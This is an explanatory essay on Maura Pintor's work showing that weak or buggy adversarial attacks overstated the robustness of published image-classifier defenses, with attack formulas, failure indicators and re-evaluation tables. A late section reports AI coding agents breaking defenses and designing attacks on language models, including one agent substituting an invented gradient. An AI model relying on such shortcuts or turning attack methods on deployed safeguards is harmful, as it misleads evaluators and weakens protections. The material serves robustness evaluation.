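# Maura Pintor's argument that weak attacks inflate published adversarial robustness results

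## What does Pintor claim, and why can a robustness result be wrong?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A spammer might use one to get a message past a filter, or a malware author to get a program past a scanner. Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, which are ways to build or train a model so that small changes no longer fool it. They usually test a defense by attacking it themselves and reporting how often the model still gives the right answer, but many of the reported figures turned out to be far too high.

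Maura Pintor is an assistant professor at the University of Cagliari in Italy, where she works on the security of machine learning. She finished her doctorate there in 2022 with a thesis titled *Towards Debugging and Improving Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

Pintor argues that many defenses gave a false sense of security because the attacks on them had failed, while the models had become little or no harder to fool. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021; published at NeurIPS 2022) goes further and reports that tests of six recent defenses were also unreliable. Most of these defenses came from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models. A lot of earlier work already supported the idea that published robustness numbers were too high, but casting doubt on the leaderboard was new and requires much more evidence.

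### How an attack works

In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*, a keynote talk in Porto, Pintor (2025) shows the usual illustration of an adversarial example. A model correctly labels a photograph of a school bus with 94% confidence. After a change that a person can hardly see, the model labels the photograph an ostrich with 97% confidence.

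Finding such a change is an optimization problem. To the model, a picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and color. The model computes a score for every class and answers with the highest. A loss function turns those scores into a single number that measures how far the answer is from some chosen label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. An attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture. Pintor and colleagues write the problem like this:

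minimize L(x + δ, yₜ; θ) over δ

subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1

Here x is the original picture and δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to its numbers. The label yₜ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed. The loss L is low when the model assigns the changed picture to yₜ. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer replaces yₜ with the true label and flips the sign of L, which pushes the picture away from the true label.

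The first constraint is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single number in the picture, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 0.031, so no color value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a budget of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognizable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into solid gray. They concede that real attackers don't respect budgets of this kind, but they use them because a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail a realistic one.

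Nobody can try every δ, so attackers follow the gradient. For each number in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved a little. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes many small steps along it:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

This is the version for the ℓ∞ norm. Each step moves every number by the step size α in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection Π then moves any number that has exceeded the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.031 and the step size is 0.010. Three upward steps bring it to 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, so the projection puts it back at 0.531.

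The person running the attack has to make many choices. The attack stops early if it takes too few steps, and jumps over the solution if the steps are too large. The search may also get stuck in dips in the loss. One of Pintor's Porto slides reduces a security test to three lines of code: import PGD from some "awesome" library, run it on the model, and count the errors. This code prints a number whether or not the attack worked.

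### Why the result is only an upper bound

That number is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without an attack. An attack fools it on 30 of those, which leaves 60, so the published robust accuracy is 60%. Then somebody runs a better attack on the same model with the same budget and fools it on 85 of the 90, so robust accuracy falls to 5%. The first attack missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 55 more images.

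What everyone wants to know is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack can only lower the estimate of that share by finding examples, so the measured figure is either equal to the true one or above it. Even the 5% may be too high. Mistakes in the attack therefore nearly always flatter the defense. (An attack that cheated by exceeding its budget would err the other way, but anyone can catch that by measuring δ.)

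Several attacks together give a tighter bound than any one of them if the tester counts an image as robust only when every attack has failed on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30 images, with no overlap, the number of robust images falls from 90 to 30. Reported separately, each attack would give a robust accuracy of 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image for this reason.

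A flawed test does not prove that a defense is weak. If the attack malfunctioned, we learn very little from the reported figure, and the model might still be robust. To show that it isn't, someone has to produce adversarial examples that fool it.

Formal verification proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given input. This gives a lower bound on robustness that no future attack can break. But Carlini and colleagues say the computation is often intractable even for modestly sized networks, and the methods that do scale mostly need a network designed to make the proof easier. The proofs also cover only the particular images checked. In 2019 the best unproven defenses seemed orders of magnitude more robust than anything provable, but that estimate came from attacks and so may have been too high. The gap has not closed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*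 (2026), a paper on attacks against models that handle both images and text, finds no defense that satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

### The Padua talk

Pintor put her case most directly in *Where ML Security Is Broken and How to Fix It*, a talk she gave in Padua on 14 December 2023. She argued that researchers would like to establish that no adversarial example exists, but in reality "we can only 'falsify' the robustness claims" by finding one (Pintor, 2023). She compared this to software testing, where a program that passes its tests may still have bugs. Programmers cope because they have debuggers and can measure coverage, the share of the code their tests have run. She said that people who test robustness had no debugging tools, and asked what coverage their tests had.

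She sorted the field's troubles into three "bugs", each with a fix:

- The available attacks are slow, hard to configure and limited. Some need a great many steps, and one works only in the ℓ2 norm. Her fix is better attacks, such as the Fast Minimum-Norm attack that she published in 2021 with Fabio Roli, Wieland Brendel and Battista Biggio. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so one run gives a picture of robustness at every budget, where PGD covers only the budget the tester chose.
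- Nobody has tools for debugging an attack. Her fix is to track what the attack does while it runs and to compute warning signals from that, the six "indicators of attack failure".
- Most tests assume ideal conditions. A real attacker may have no access to the model and may need a perturbation that survives being printed and photographed. Her fix is to build attacks on a surrogate, a stand-in model, and to make physical ones such as adversarial patches.

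Pintor's thesis covers much of the same material and describes a further use for surrogate models. When the target model's gradients are useless, an attack computed on a surrogate may still work on the target. If it does, the tester learns that the gradients were the problem.

The second item bears on published results. The comparison with software is fair, but Pintor and colleagues acknowledge a limit: a stronger attack might still succeed even when none of their warnings goes off. Because their checks cover known faults, a tester can learn that an attack went wrong in a familiar way, but not that the search was thorough. The checks therefore don't answer the question about coverage that Pintor raised in Padua.

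Toward the end of the talk, she asked the audience, "Do we want to spend the next 10 years like this?" Two years later, in Porto, she presented the same three problems. She added that generative AI had enlarged the attack surface and urged against repeating the old mistakes there.

### Earlier work on broken defenses

By the time Pintor began to publish on this, researchers had been breaking each other's defenses for years. Much of what she says about failed attacks goes back to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine were said to hold against an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, noisy or misleading, so an attack that follows them fails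 to find adversarial examples that exist. They broke six of these seven defenses completely and one partly.

A defense can obfuscate its gradients by including a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the real model forward and used a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient, a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Other defenses behave randomly, which makes any single gradient mostly noise, so Athalye's team averaged over many random draws (Expectation over Transformation). Where a very long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables. One group had dismissed a stronger attack on its randomized defense as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

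The published results for thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, contained a sign that its reported robustness was wrong. The original paper reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defense was combined with adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself. The original paper had also reported that adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access to the defended model could use those same examples, so the 80% figure could not have been right.

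The version of adversarial training from Aleksander Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attackers could not invalidate the group's claims. This limits how far to take Pintor's argument, because it shows that a defense can survive careful testing. Seven out of nine is probably the best available estimate of how common the problem was, because the researchers took the defenses at one conference that met their criteria instead of choosing easy targets, but it covers only that conference in one year.

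Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into guidelines in February 2019. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack stronger, for example, the attack had not finished. An attack with no perturbation budget to limit it should succeed every time. But the checklist opens with a warning not to follow it mindlessly, and they call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. They wanted people to think like an attacker. In a footnote, they state a short version of Pintor's thesis, that attacks very often fail only because of "a (correctable) error in how they are being applied".

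The guidelines also report that for every ten papers proposing a defense, one re-examined older defenses. In the ICLR study, they note, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that almost nobody in 2017 tested a defense with an adaptive attack, but nearly everybody did by 2020. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense. The researchers then attacked thirteen recent defenses from top conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below the reported figure. They needed no new techniques, and called the problem "methodological rather than technical".

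One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners Take All, has a loss so jagged that a single gradient is nearly useless. Its developers ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% accuracy for the adversarially trained version. An attack that ran for 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20,000 random perturbations reduced that to 0.16%. Another defense, which used a separate detector for each class, is a more worrying case because Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had "done everything right" and expected it to survive. The original attack wasted its budget by trying to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when fooling one was enough. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

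Eleven percent is still above zero, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of these ideas may have merit. They also chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the field. Pintor and colleagues use the result to show that people neglected the 2019 guidelines. They describe all thirteen defenses as published after those guidelines, which is slightly wrong because at least one dates from 2018. Their general point still holds, because people who knew about obfuscated gradients and tried to test adaptively got their evaluations wrong.

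### What Pintor adds

Pintor argues that good advice was not enough, because applying it took an expert. Slides for an early version of *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, list the limits of the existing approaches as "manual process, qualitative metrics, only suggestions". The paper instead offers numbers that a program computes from the attack run, one input at a time. With these, a researcher could notice that an attack had not converged, or had found an adversarial example and then thrown it away, without needing Carlini's expertise.

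Pintor claims to have automated mainly the detection of failed attacks, rather than the invention of better ones. Her claim therefore conflicts less than it might seem with the stated key message of Tramèr and colleagues, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Some repairs are mechanical, such as returning the best point an attack found instead of the last one. Harder repairs require someone to design a new loss for a new defense. Pintor and colleagues agree that automating these is not trivial, and they call their procedure "semi-automated".

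Pintor is continuing her predecessors' project with some of the same researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-authored *Indicators of Attack Failure* as well as the 2018 study, the 2019 guidelines and the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. Wieland Brendel, who worked on the guidelines and the 2020 paper, co-authored Pintor's Fast Minimum-Norm attack. In the spring of 2020, Pintor was a visiting student at the University of Tübingen, where Brendel then worked.

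## How do attacks fail, and how can the failure be detected?

Pintor and colleagues reduce nearly all gradient-based attacks to one short algorithm, so that they can trace each kind of failure to the step that causes it:

1. Choose a starting point. It can be the original input, a randomly shifted copy of it, or an input from the class the attacker wants.
2. Choose the model to attack. This is normally the target, but an attacker who finds the target's gradients unusable may work on a surrogate instead.
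3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take a step of size α.
4. Project the point back inside the budget. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken n steps.
5. Return the best point on the whole path, which is the one with the lowest loss among those that fool the target.

Pintor and her coauthors describe six faults, F1 to F6. Each has an indicator, I1 to I6, that is 1 if the attack on a given input shows signs of the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Other researchers had already described all the faults except F3 and F6.

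| Fault | Where it enters | The indicator fires when | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, shattered gradients | Gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| F2, stochastic gradients | Gradient | The loss varies widely between neighboring inputs | EoT |
| F3, implementation error | Returned point | The path contains an adversarial example but the result is not one | Keep the best point |
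| F4, non-converging attack | Step size, number of steps | The loss is still falling at the end | More or larger steps |
| F5, non-adaptive attack | Choice of model | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | A loss and surrogate that cover the whole defense |
| F6, unreachable misclassification | Path of the search | The attack fails even with no budget | A different loss |

### Faults in the model and the loss

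F1 and F2 come from the defended model and the loss function. They spoil any gradient-based attack, even a carefully programmed one.

Shattered gradients (F1) occur when some component of the model has no usable slope. If a defense rounds every pixel to one decimal place, 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4. A tiny change to the pixel then doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The cause can also be purely numerical. Defensive distillation, a defense from 2016, trains a model to give extremely confident answers. Suppose such a model scores the right class at 200 and every other class at 0. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives each wrong class about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero.

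I1 is triggered when the gradient at an input is zero or computing it produces an error. The fix is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the smooth substitute that Athalye's team used. Pintor and colleagues choose the simplest substitute, which treats the component blocking the gradient as if it passed its input through unchanged. This is reasonable for rounding or JPEG compression, where the output stays close to the input. For defensive distillation, they had the attack use the raw scores instead of the probabilities. I1 does not detect gradients that exist but point in a useless direction.

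With stochastic gradients (F2), the attacker can compute a gradient, but following it does not reliably lower the loss. Some models cause this through randomness, such as a defense that applies a random geometric transformation to every picture. Others, like k-Winners Take All, are deterministic but have a very jagged loss. The attacker can fix the problem by averaging gradients, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT), though this can take a lot of computation. For k-Winners Take All, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 perturbations at every step.

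To detect F2 they measure how much the loss changes in the immediate neighborhood of an input:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

L₀ is the loss at the input, and L₁ to Lₛ are the losses at s random neighbors. Pintor and her coauthors use 100 neighbors within a radius of 0.001, and I2 fires if V is at least 10%. If the loss at a picture is 2.0 and the losses at its neighbors differ by 0.5 on average, V is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, so I2 fires. The loss has changed by a quarter, on average, over a distance much too small to matter to anyone looking at the picture.

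The exact threshold hardly mattered for the nine models Pintor and her co-authors used to set it. V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 for the two noisy models, and no more than about 0.03 for any of the other seven. They chose a low threshold because they considered missing a flawed evaluation much worse than flagging a sound one. But they demonstrated the indicator on the same nine models, which tells us little about how often it would be wrong on others. I2 also can't replace I1, because a completely flat loss is completely stable, and defensive distillation therefore scored a V of exactly zero.

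The paper's text and pseudo-code also give different neighborhood sizes for I2, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. The text describes an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, while the pseudo-code changes each number in the input independently by up to 0.0005 in either direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the pseudo-code puts a typical neighbor at about 16 times the radius given in the text.

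### Faults in running the attack

F3 to F6 arise when the attack runs. F3 is a programming error. An attack may cross into a region where the model answers wrongly, keep stepping, and end up back where the model answers correctly. If the code returns the last point, it discards an adversarial example it had already found. I3 fires when this happens, and a wrapper that keeps the best point so far fixes it. On k-Winners Take All, I3 fired for 23% of the test images under the original attack, so this error alone added 23 points to the measured robust accuracy.

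Pintor and colleagues found the error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They suspected that earlier versions of the libraries had the same error and wanted every defense tested with them to be tested again. An older TensorFlow version of CleverHans supports this suspicion, since its loop also keeps only the latest point. AutoAttack has a related fault. It returns the original input when it finds no adversarial example, which is a problem in transfer attacks because a perturbation that narrowly fails on the surrogate may still fool the target.

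Torchattacks still had this error in mid-2026, years after the paper. Its latest PGD code overwrote the image at every step and returned the one from the last step. Users of the other three libraries can check for the error by seeing whether the attack loop in the code stores the best point.

Some libraries do offer this repair. ARES has a "use_best" option that keeps the point with the most favorable loss, which is nearly the right rule, but a favorable loss doesn't guarantee an error. Suppose an attack tries to raise the loss on the true label in a ten-class problem. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly, it still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of about 1.2. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.8. The algorithm of Pintor and colleagues avoids this problem by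 first checking which points fool the model.

SecML-Torch, the Cagliari group's library, has "trackers" that record what happens during an attack. They work only with the library's native version of PGD, but the default is Foolbox's version, so a user who accepts the defaults gets no record to help debug the attack. Such differences between libraries are common enough that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces a benchmark, AttackBench, that ranks implementations of attacks as well as the attacks themselves.

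An attack that has not converged (F4) stopped while it was still making progress. The developers of thermometer encoding used only 7 steps of PGD, and those of a defense called Ensemble Diversity used 10. I4 gets at the same thing as the doubling test in the 2019 guidelines, but from a single run. The raw loss often bounces up and down, so the indicator follows the best loss so far, L̂, and asks how much of the total improvement came in the last k steps:

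D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Pintor and colleagues set k to 10, and I4 fires if D is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run but is still 0.8 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps then account for 0.3 of the total improvement of 1.5, so D is 20%. I4 fires, and the attack should run longer.

In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the entire run, so D is 1 whenever the attack makes any progress, as it was for Ensemble Diversity. An attack that makes no progress has a flat curve, which looks like convergence. If the steps are too large, the search may jump back and forth without improving on an early point. D is then close to zero, although smaller steps might have found an adversarial example. The only listed repair is to use larger steps or more of them.

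A non-adaptive attack (F5) targets the wrong model. Das and colleagues proposed a defense that compresses every picture with JPEG before classifying it. Because they couldn't compute a gradient through the compression, they attacked the model without it, in effect a poor surrogate, and then tried the resulting pictures on the full defense. They also used DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two classes, so a small difference between the models was enough to make the attack fail. I5 fires when the final picture fools the surrogate but no point on the attack path fools the real target. It fired for 78% of the images when Pintor and colleagues repeated this test. They fixed the attack by using BPDA to handle the compression and PGD, which continues past the boundary until the model is confident in the wrong answer.

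I5 measures only part of what people usually mean by "adaptive". One defense, which Tramèr and colleagues later broke, used a separate detector for each class. Its developers tested it with an attack that targeted the detectors but used a bad loss. The surrogate and the target were the same model, so I5 would probably have stayed at 0.

In unreachable misclassification (F6), the search gets stuck, for example in a flat region of the loss. To detect this, the tester runs the same attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Adversarial examples must then exist, because the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. If the attack still fails, indicator I6 flags the failure.

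Deep Neural Rejection, a defense by several of Pintor's co-authors, adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. Attacks on it moved into regions where the model rejected everything and the gradient was useless, so the repair was a loss that steers the attack away from the rejection class. Another defense, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, looked robust partly because its developers had left the sign operation out of PGD. If the entries of the gradient are around 0.000001, a step size of 0.01 moves each pixel by about 0.00000001, and fifty such steps use almost none of a perturbation budget of 0.031. With the sign operation, each step moves each pixel by the full 0.01. Pintor and colleagues count restoring the sign operation as a repair for F6, although it doesn't change the loss, so their categories are a little imprecise.

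I6 needs the most care of the six, and it is the only one that fired on the leading benchmark models. It can fire just because the attack is too short. The original test of Ensemble Diversity took 10 steps of 0.003, so even without a budget it could move a pixel by no more than 0.03, which is less than its normal budget. I6 fired on 3 of 10 images there, and the actual fault was F4. I6 can also fire when an attack without a budget searches the permitted region quite well but then gets stuck far from the original picture, in a region that the real attack is not allowed to enter. I6 therefore gives the tester only a reason to suspect that a better attack would find an adversarial example, whereas the tester already has one when I3 fires.

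### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues recommend running the checks in a fixed order. The tester first computes I1 and I2 on ten random inputs, because attacking the full set would waste time if the gradients are useless. After any repairs with BPDA or EoT, the tester runs the attack on every input and checks I3, I4 and I5. The tester then makes the matching repairs and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has triggered, the tester computes I6, again on ten inputs. This order also keeps testers from mistaking short attacks for stuck ones.

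The checks take little compute. I2 needs about 1,000 forward passes for ten inputs, while an ordinary attack of 100 steps on 100 images needs about 20,000 forward and backward passes. I3 and I4 need little more than a record of the attack's path.

For I1, I2 and I6, a single input out of the ten is enough to report a fault, which makes the protocol sensitive but also raises the risk of false alarms. If one image in twenty triggered an indicator for some harmless reason, a sample of ten would produce a warning about 40% of the time. No indicator fired in four tests that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, which is reassuring but limited evidence. The tests covered an undefended image model, an adversarially trained one, an Android malware detector and a network that recognizes spoken words.

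The indicators also work on other kinds of data with few changes. MalConv, a network that detects malicious Windows programs, reads raw bytes, and bytes with similar values may have unrelated meanings. For this model, I2 therefore has to sample neighbors in the network's internal representation of the bytes and convert them back to bytes.

Even if all six indicators stay at 0, the tester can't conclude that the defense is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge.

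### Automating the difficult repairs

In 2022, people still had to design the repairs for F5 and F6, though Adaptive AutoAttack, from 2021, offered a partial solution by searching through many combinations of settings and losses. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that it beats AutoAttack by some margin, but it needs much more computation and cannot detect why an attack failed.

AI agents that write and run code can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on two sets of image-classifier defenses, one of published research code and one of tidy versions of known defenses that Carlini and a colleague had written as course exercises. In the final version, from July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research implementations, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of those implementations. Agents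 have improved a lot since then, so 37% is almost certainly too low for current ones.

The test comes close to a tester's job. An agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the model, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. In the first version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. They warn that such a result isn't conclusive evidence against the defense, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

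Their first version, from March 2025, has outdated scores but describes where the agents got stuck. General-purpose coding agents broke no defenses, but the agents did much better when they had to work in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that to a full attack. Like the protocol of Pintor and colleagues, this makes the agent confirm that the gradient is usable before relying on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on real code at the time, got through the four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of 51 defenses. So 20 of its 40 failures came before any attack began, because it couldn't get the research code into a usable form. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, where they kept calling functions that didn't exist.

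Most of the other failures resemble ones Pintor describes. Nine defenses had components that the agent couldn't make differentiable (F1). In another nine, the agent obtained a gradient that didn't help it find adversarial examples. In one of these, it had replaced a difficult component with an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels. I1 would not detect this because the gradient isn't zero, but I6 probably would. When a full attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving agents a published attack on the same defense didn't help much.

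Agents have since begun to invent attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used an agent to design attack algorithms for language models that clearly outperformed all the existing ones they compared. This result concerns a different kind of model, but designing a new loss or search method is similar work.

When an agent's attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by running its images through the model and counting the errors. A failure is less informative, because it may mean only that the attack stopped early or followed a useless gradient. The tester would have to check the attack for the same six faults as one written by a person.

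## Do the repaired evaluations bear the claim out?

To test their indicators, Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attack on each of seven published defenses, using 100 images each time. They then used the indicators to repair each attack and ran it again. For comparison, they also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD is the first part of AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that serves as the standard robustness test. They ran APGD with both cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and DLR, a loss that compares the model's raw scores. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack.

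| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

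With 100 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true robust accuracy of about 3%. But the smallest fall between the original and repaired attacks is 32 points, so chance can't explain any of the falls.

### Two of the repairs

Ensemble Diversity consists of several networks that its developers trained to differ from one another. They tested it with an attack of ten small steps, which could take a pixel close to the edge of the budget only if every step moved it the same way. A single step in the wrong direction reduced the pixel's reach from 0.030 to 0.024. I4, the indicator for attacks that stop too early, fired on all 100 images. The loss hardly varied between neighboring inputs, so the gradients were sound and the attack only needed more steps. Pintor and colleagues ran it for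 100 steps, as Tramèr and colleagues had done before them, and robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

k-Winners Take All needed three repairs. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs, so a tiny change to the picture can change which outputs survive, and the loss jumps. The original attack took 50 steps and left 67%. I2, which detects a jagged loss, fired on all ten images in the sample. Pintor and colleagues therefore averaged over random points, with a spread as wide as the budget itself, to recover the general slope beneath the jumps. They also made the attack keep its best point, which accounts for 23 of the 58 points by which accuracy fell. Finally, they let it run longer.

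That left robust accuracy at 9%. I4 still fired on 6% of the images, and I6, which detects an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation, fired on two out of ten. The attack was probably still too weak, because Tramèr and colleagues had used heavier averaging to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defense almost to zero.

The original attack on input transformations, a defense that randomly alters every picture before classifying it, had come even closer to success. I3 fired on 33 images, about as many as the 32 that counted as robust. The attack had apparently found an adversarial example for nearly all of them and discarded it, though some of these examples may have worked only by chance, because the model's prediction for the same picture varies.

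### How much the seven cases prove

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defenses because other researchers had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators would have detected known mistakes, but it doesn't measure how common such mistakes are.

Deep Neural Rejection is the exception, since nobody had broken it before. Four of its developers also co-wrote *Indicators of Attack Failure*, so they were exposing an error in their own work. Its failure is the best evidence in the table that the method can find something new, but it is one case, and the people who found the error already knew the defense well.

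Pintor and colleagues also tested some defenses in versions that differ from the published ones, and their figures apply to the versions they tested. They rebuilt defensive distillation themselves, used only one of the several detectors in Turning a Weakness into a Strength, and combined JPEG compression with an extra layer that another team had designed to stop people from copying a model.

The APGD columns suggest that a tester could often have skipped the diagnosis. For four of the seven defenses, the better of the two APGD runs came within two points of the repaired attack or beat it. But the tester would have needed both losses. With cross-entropy, APGD did worse on defensive distillation than the original attack had. With DLR, it left Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 68% because it couldn't evade the detector. DLR also did badly against Deep Neural Rejection, which tends to give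 every class nearly the same score on unfamiliar inputs. The loss saturated because DLR divides by a difference between scores.

On the other three defenses, the best APGD results left robust accuracy at 28%, 12% and 51%. Two of these defenses have noisy gradients, and APGD does no averaging. The third contains JPEG compression, which APGD can't differentiate, so Pintor and colleagues had to run APGD on the model without the compression and transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the full model. The indicators fired in all three cases, and the diagnosis clearly helped on these defenses.

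As a control, Pintor and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model with 100 steps of PGD. It kept 48% accuracy, and no indicator fired. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists what appears to be the same model at 49.25% under the full AutoAttack. The stronger test did not lower the figure, so the indicators gave the correct result in this case.

### The six leading models

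The claim about leading benchmark models rests on I6 alone. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six recent defenses, five from RobustBench and one from its developers' repository, and concluded that "all these evaluations are unreliable". They did not repair any of the six attacks, so they never showed that a better attack would lower the reported robustness. They also used only the APGD part of AutoAttack, whereas RobustBench uses all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

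Each model in the next table is named after its first developer. Cells with two figures from 2022 list the cross-entropy figure first and the DLR figure second.

| Model | I6 fired, out of 10 images | APGD, 2022 | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 10 and 10 | 90% and 90% | not listed |
| Carmon | 4 and 3 | 59% and 55% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag | 4 and 4 | 62% and 57% | 57.14% |
| Wu | 4 and 3 | 62% and 59% | 60.04% or 56.17% (two versions) |
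| Ding | 2 and 2 | 47% and 49% | 41.44% |
| Rebuffi | 4 and 5 | 64% and 65% | 56.66% to 66.56% (five versions) |

The Stutz model seems to strongly confirm Pintor's argument. *Adversarial Frontiers*, a July 2026 study by Scionis, Melis and colleagues, including Pintor, measured the model's robust accuracy at 0.0% under AutoAttack, whereas the 2022 test had found 90%. Indicator I6 had fired on every image in that earlier test, and the attack had in fact failed.

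But its developers never claimed 90%. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the model to become less confident the more a picture has changed, until it gives every class the same probability at the edge of the budget. The model is then supposed to reject any picture it isn't confident about. Without this rejection step, the model made errors on 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images under their own attack, so they had already reported a robust accuracy of about 5%. The 90% came from the APGD runs of Pintor and colleagues, so its collapse isn't evidence that the developers exaggerated.

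It is also unclear why APGD failed in 2022. In 2026, AutoAttack needed only about 195 queries per image to break the model, roughly as many as its first attack, APGD, uses. Neither Pintor and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues explain the difference. Stutz and colleagues report that the model's predictions are almost flat near the edge of the budget, and that they needed up to 1,000 steps to attack it, compared with 200 for ordinary adversarial training. The flatness might explain the 2022 failure, but it should also have hindered APGD in 2026. And Stutz and colleagues needed those steps to find errors the model was confident about, which is harder than finding any error. The 2022 and 2026 studies may have used different versions of the model. Or Pintor and colleagues may have left the rejection step on in 2022 and counted rejected images as correct, though they don't mention doing so.

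The Rebuffi result counts against the claim. Scionis and colleagues tested a model from the same line of work on 1,000 images, and its robust accuracy was 61.9% under both AutoAttack and their new ensemble, which combines attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. Raising the ensemble's allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image made no difference. I6 had fired on four or five images out of ten in 2022, but four years later there is no sign that the published robust accuracy was much too high.

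The two studies may have tested different models, because neither names the version it used. The 61.9% is closest to a version that RobustBench lists at 60.73%, but the 64% from 2022 has such a large sampling error that it is consistent with all five versions. The ensemble is also not fully independent evidence, because it includes an adapted APGD and all its attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that it therefore does not faithfully test defenses that obfuscate gradients.

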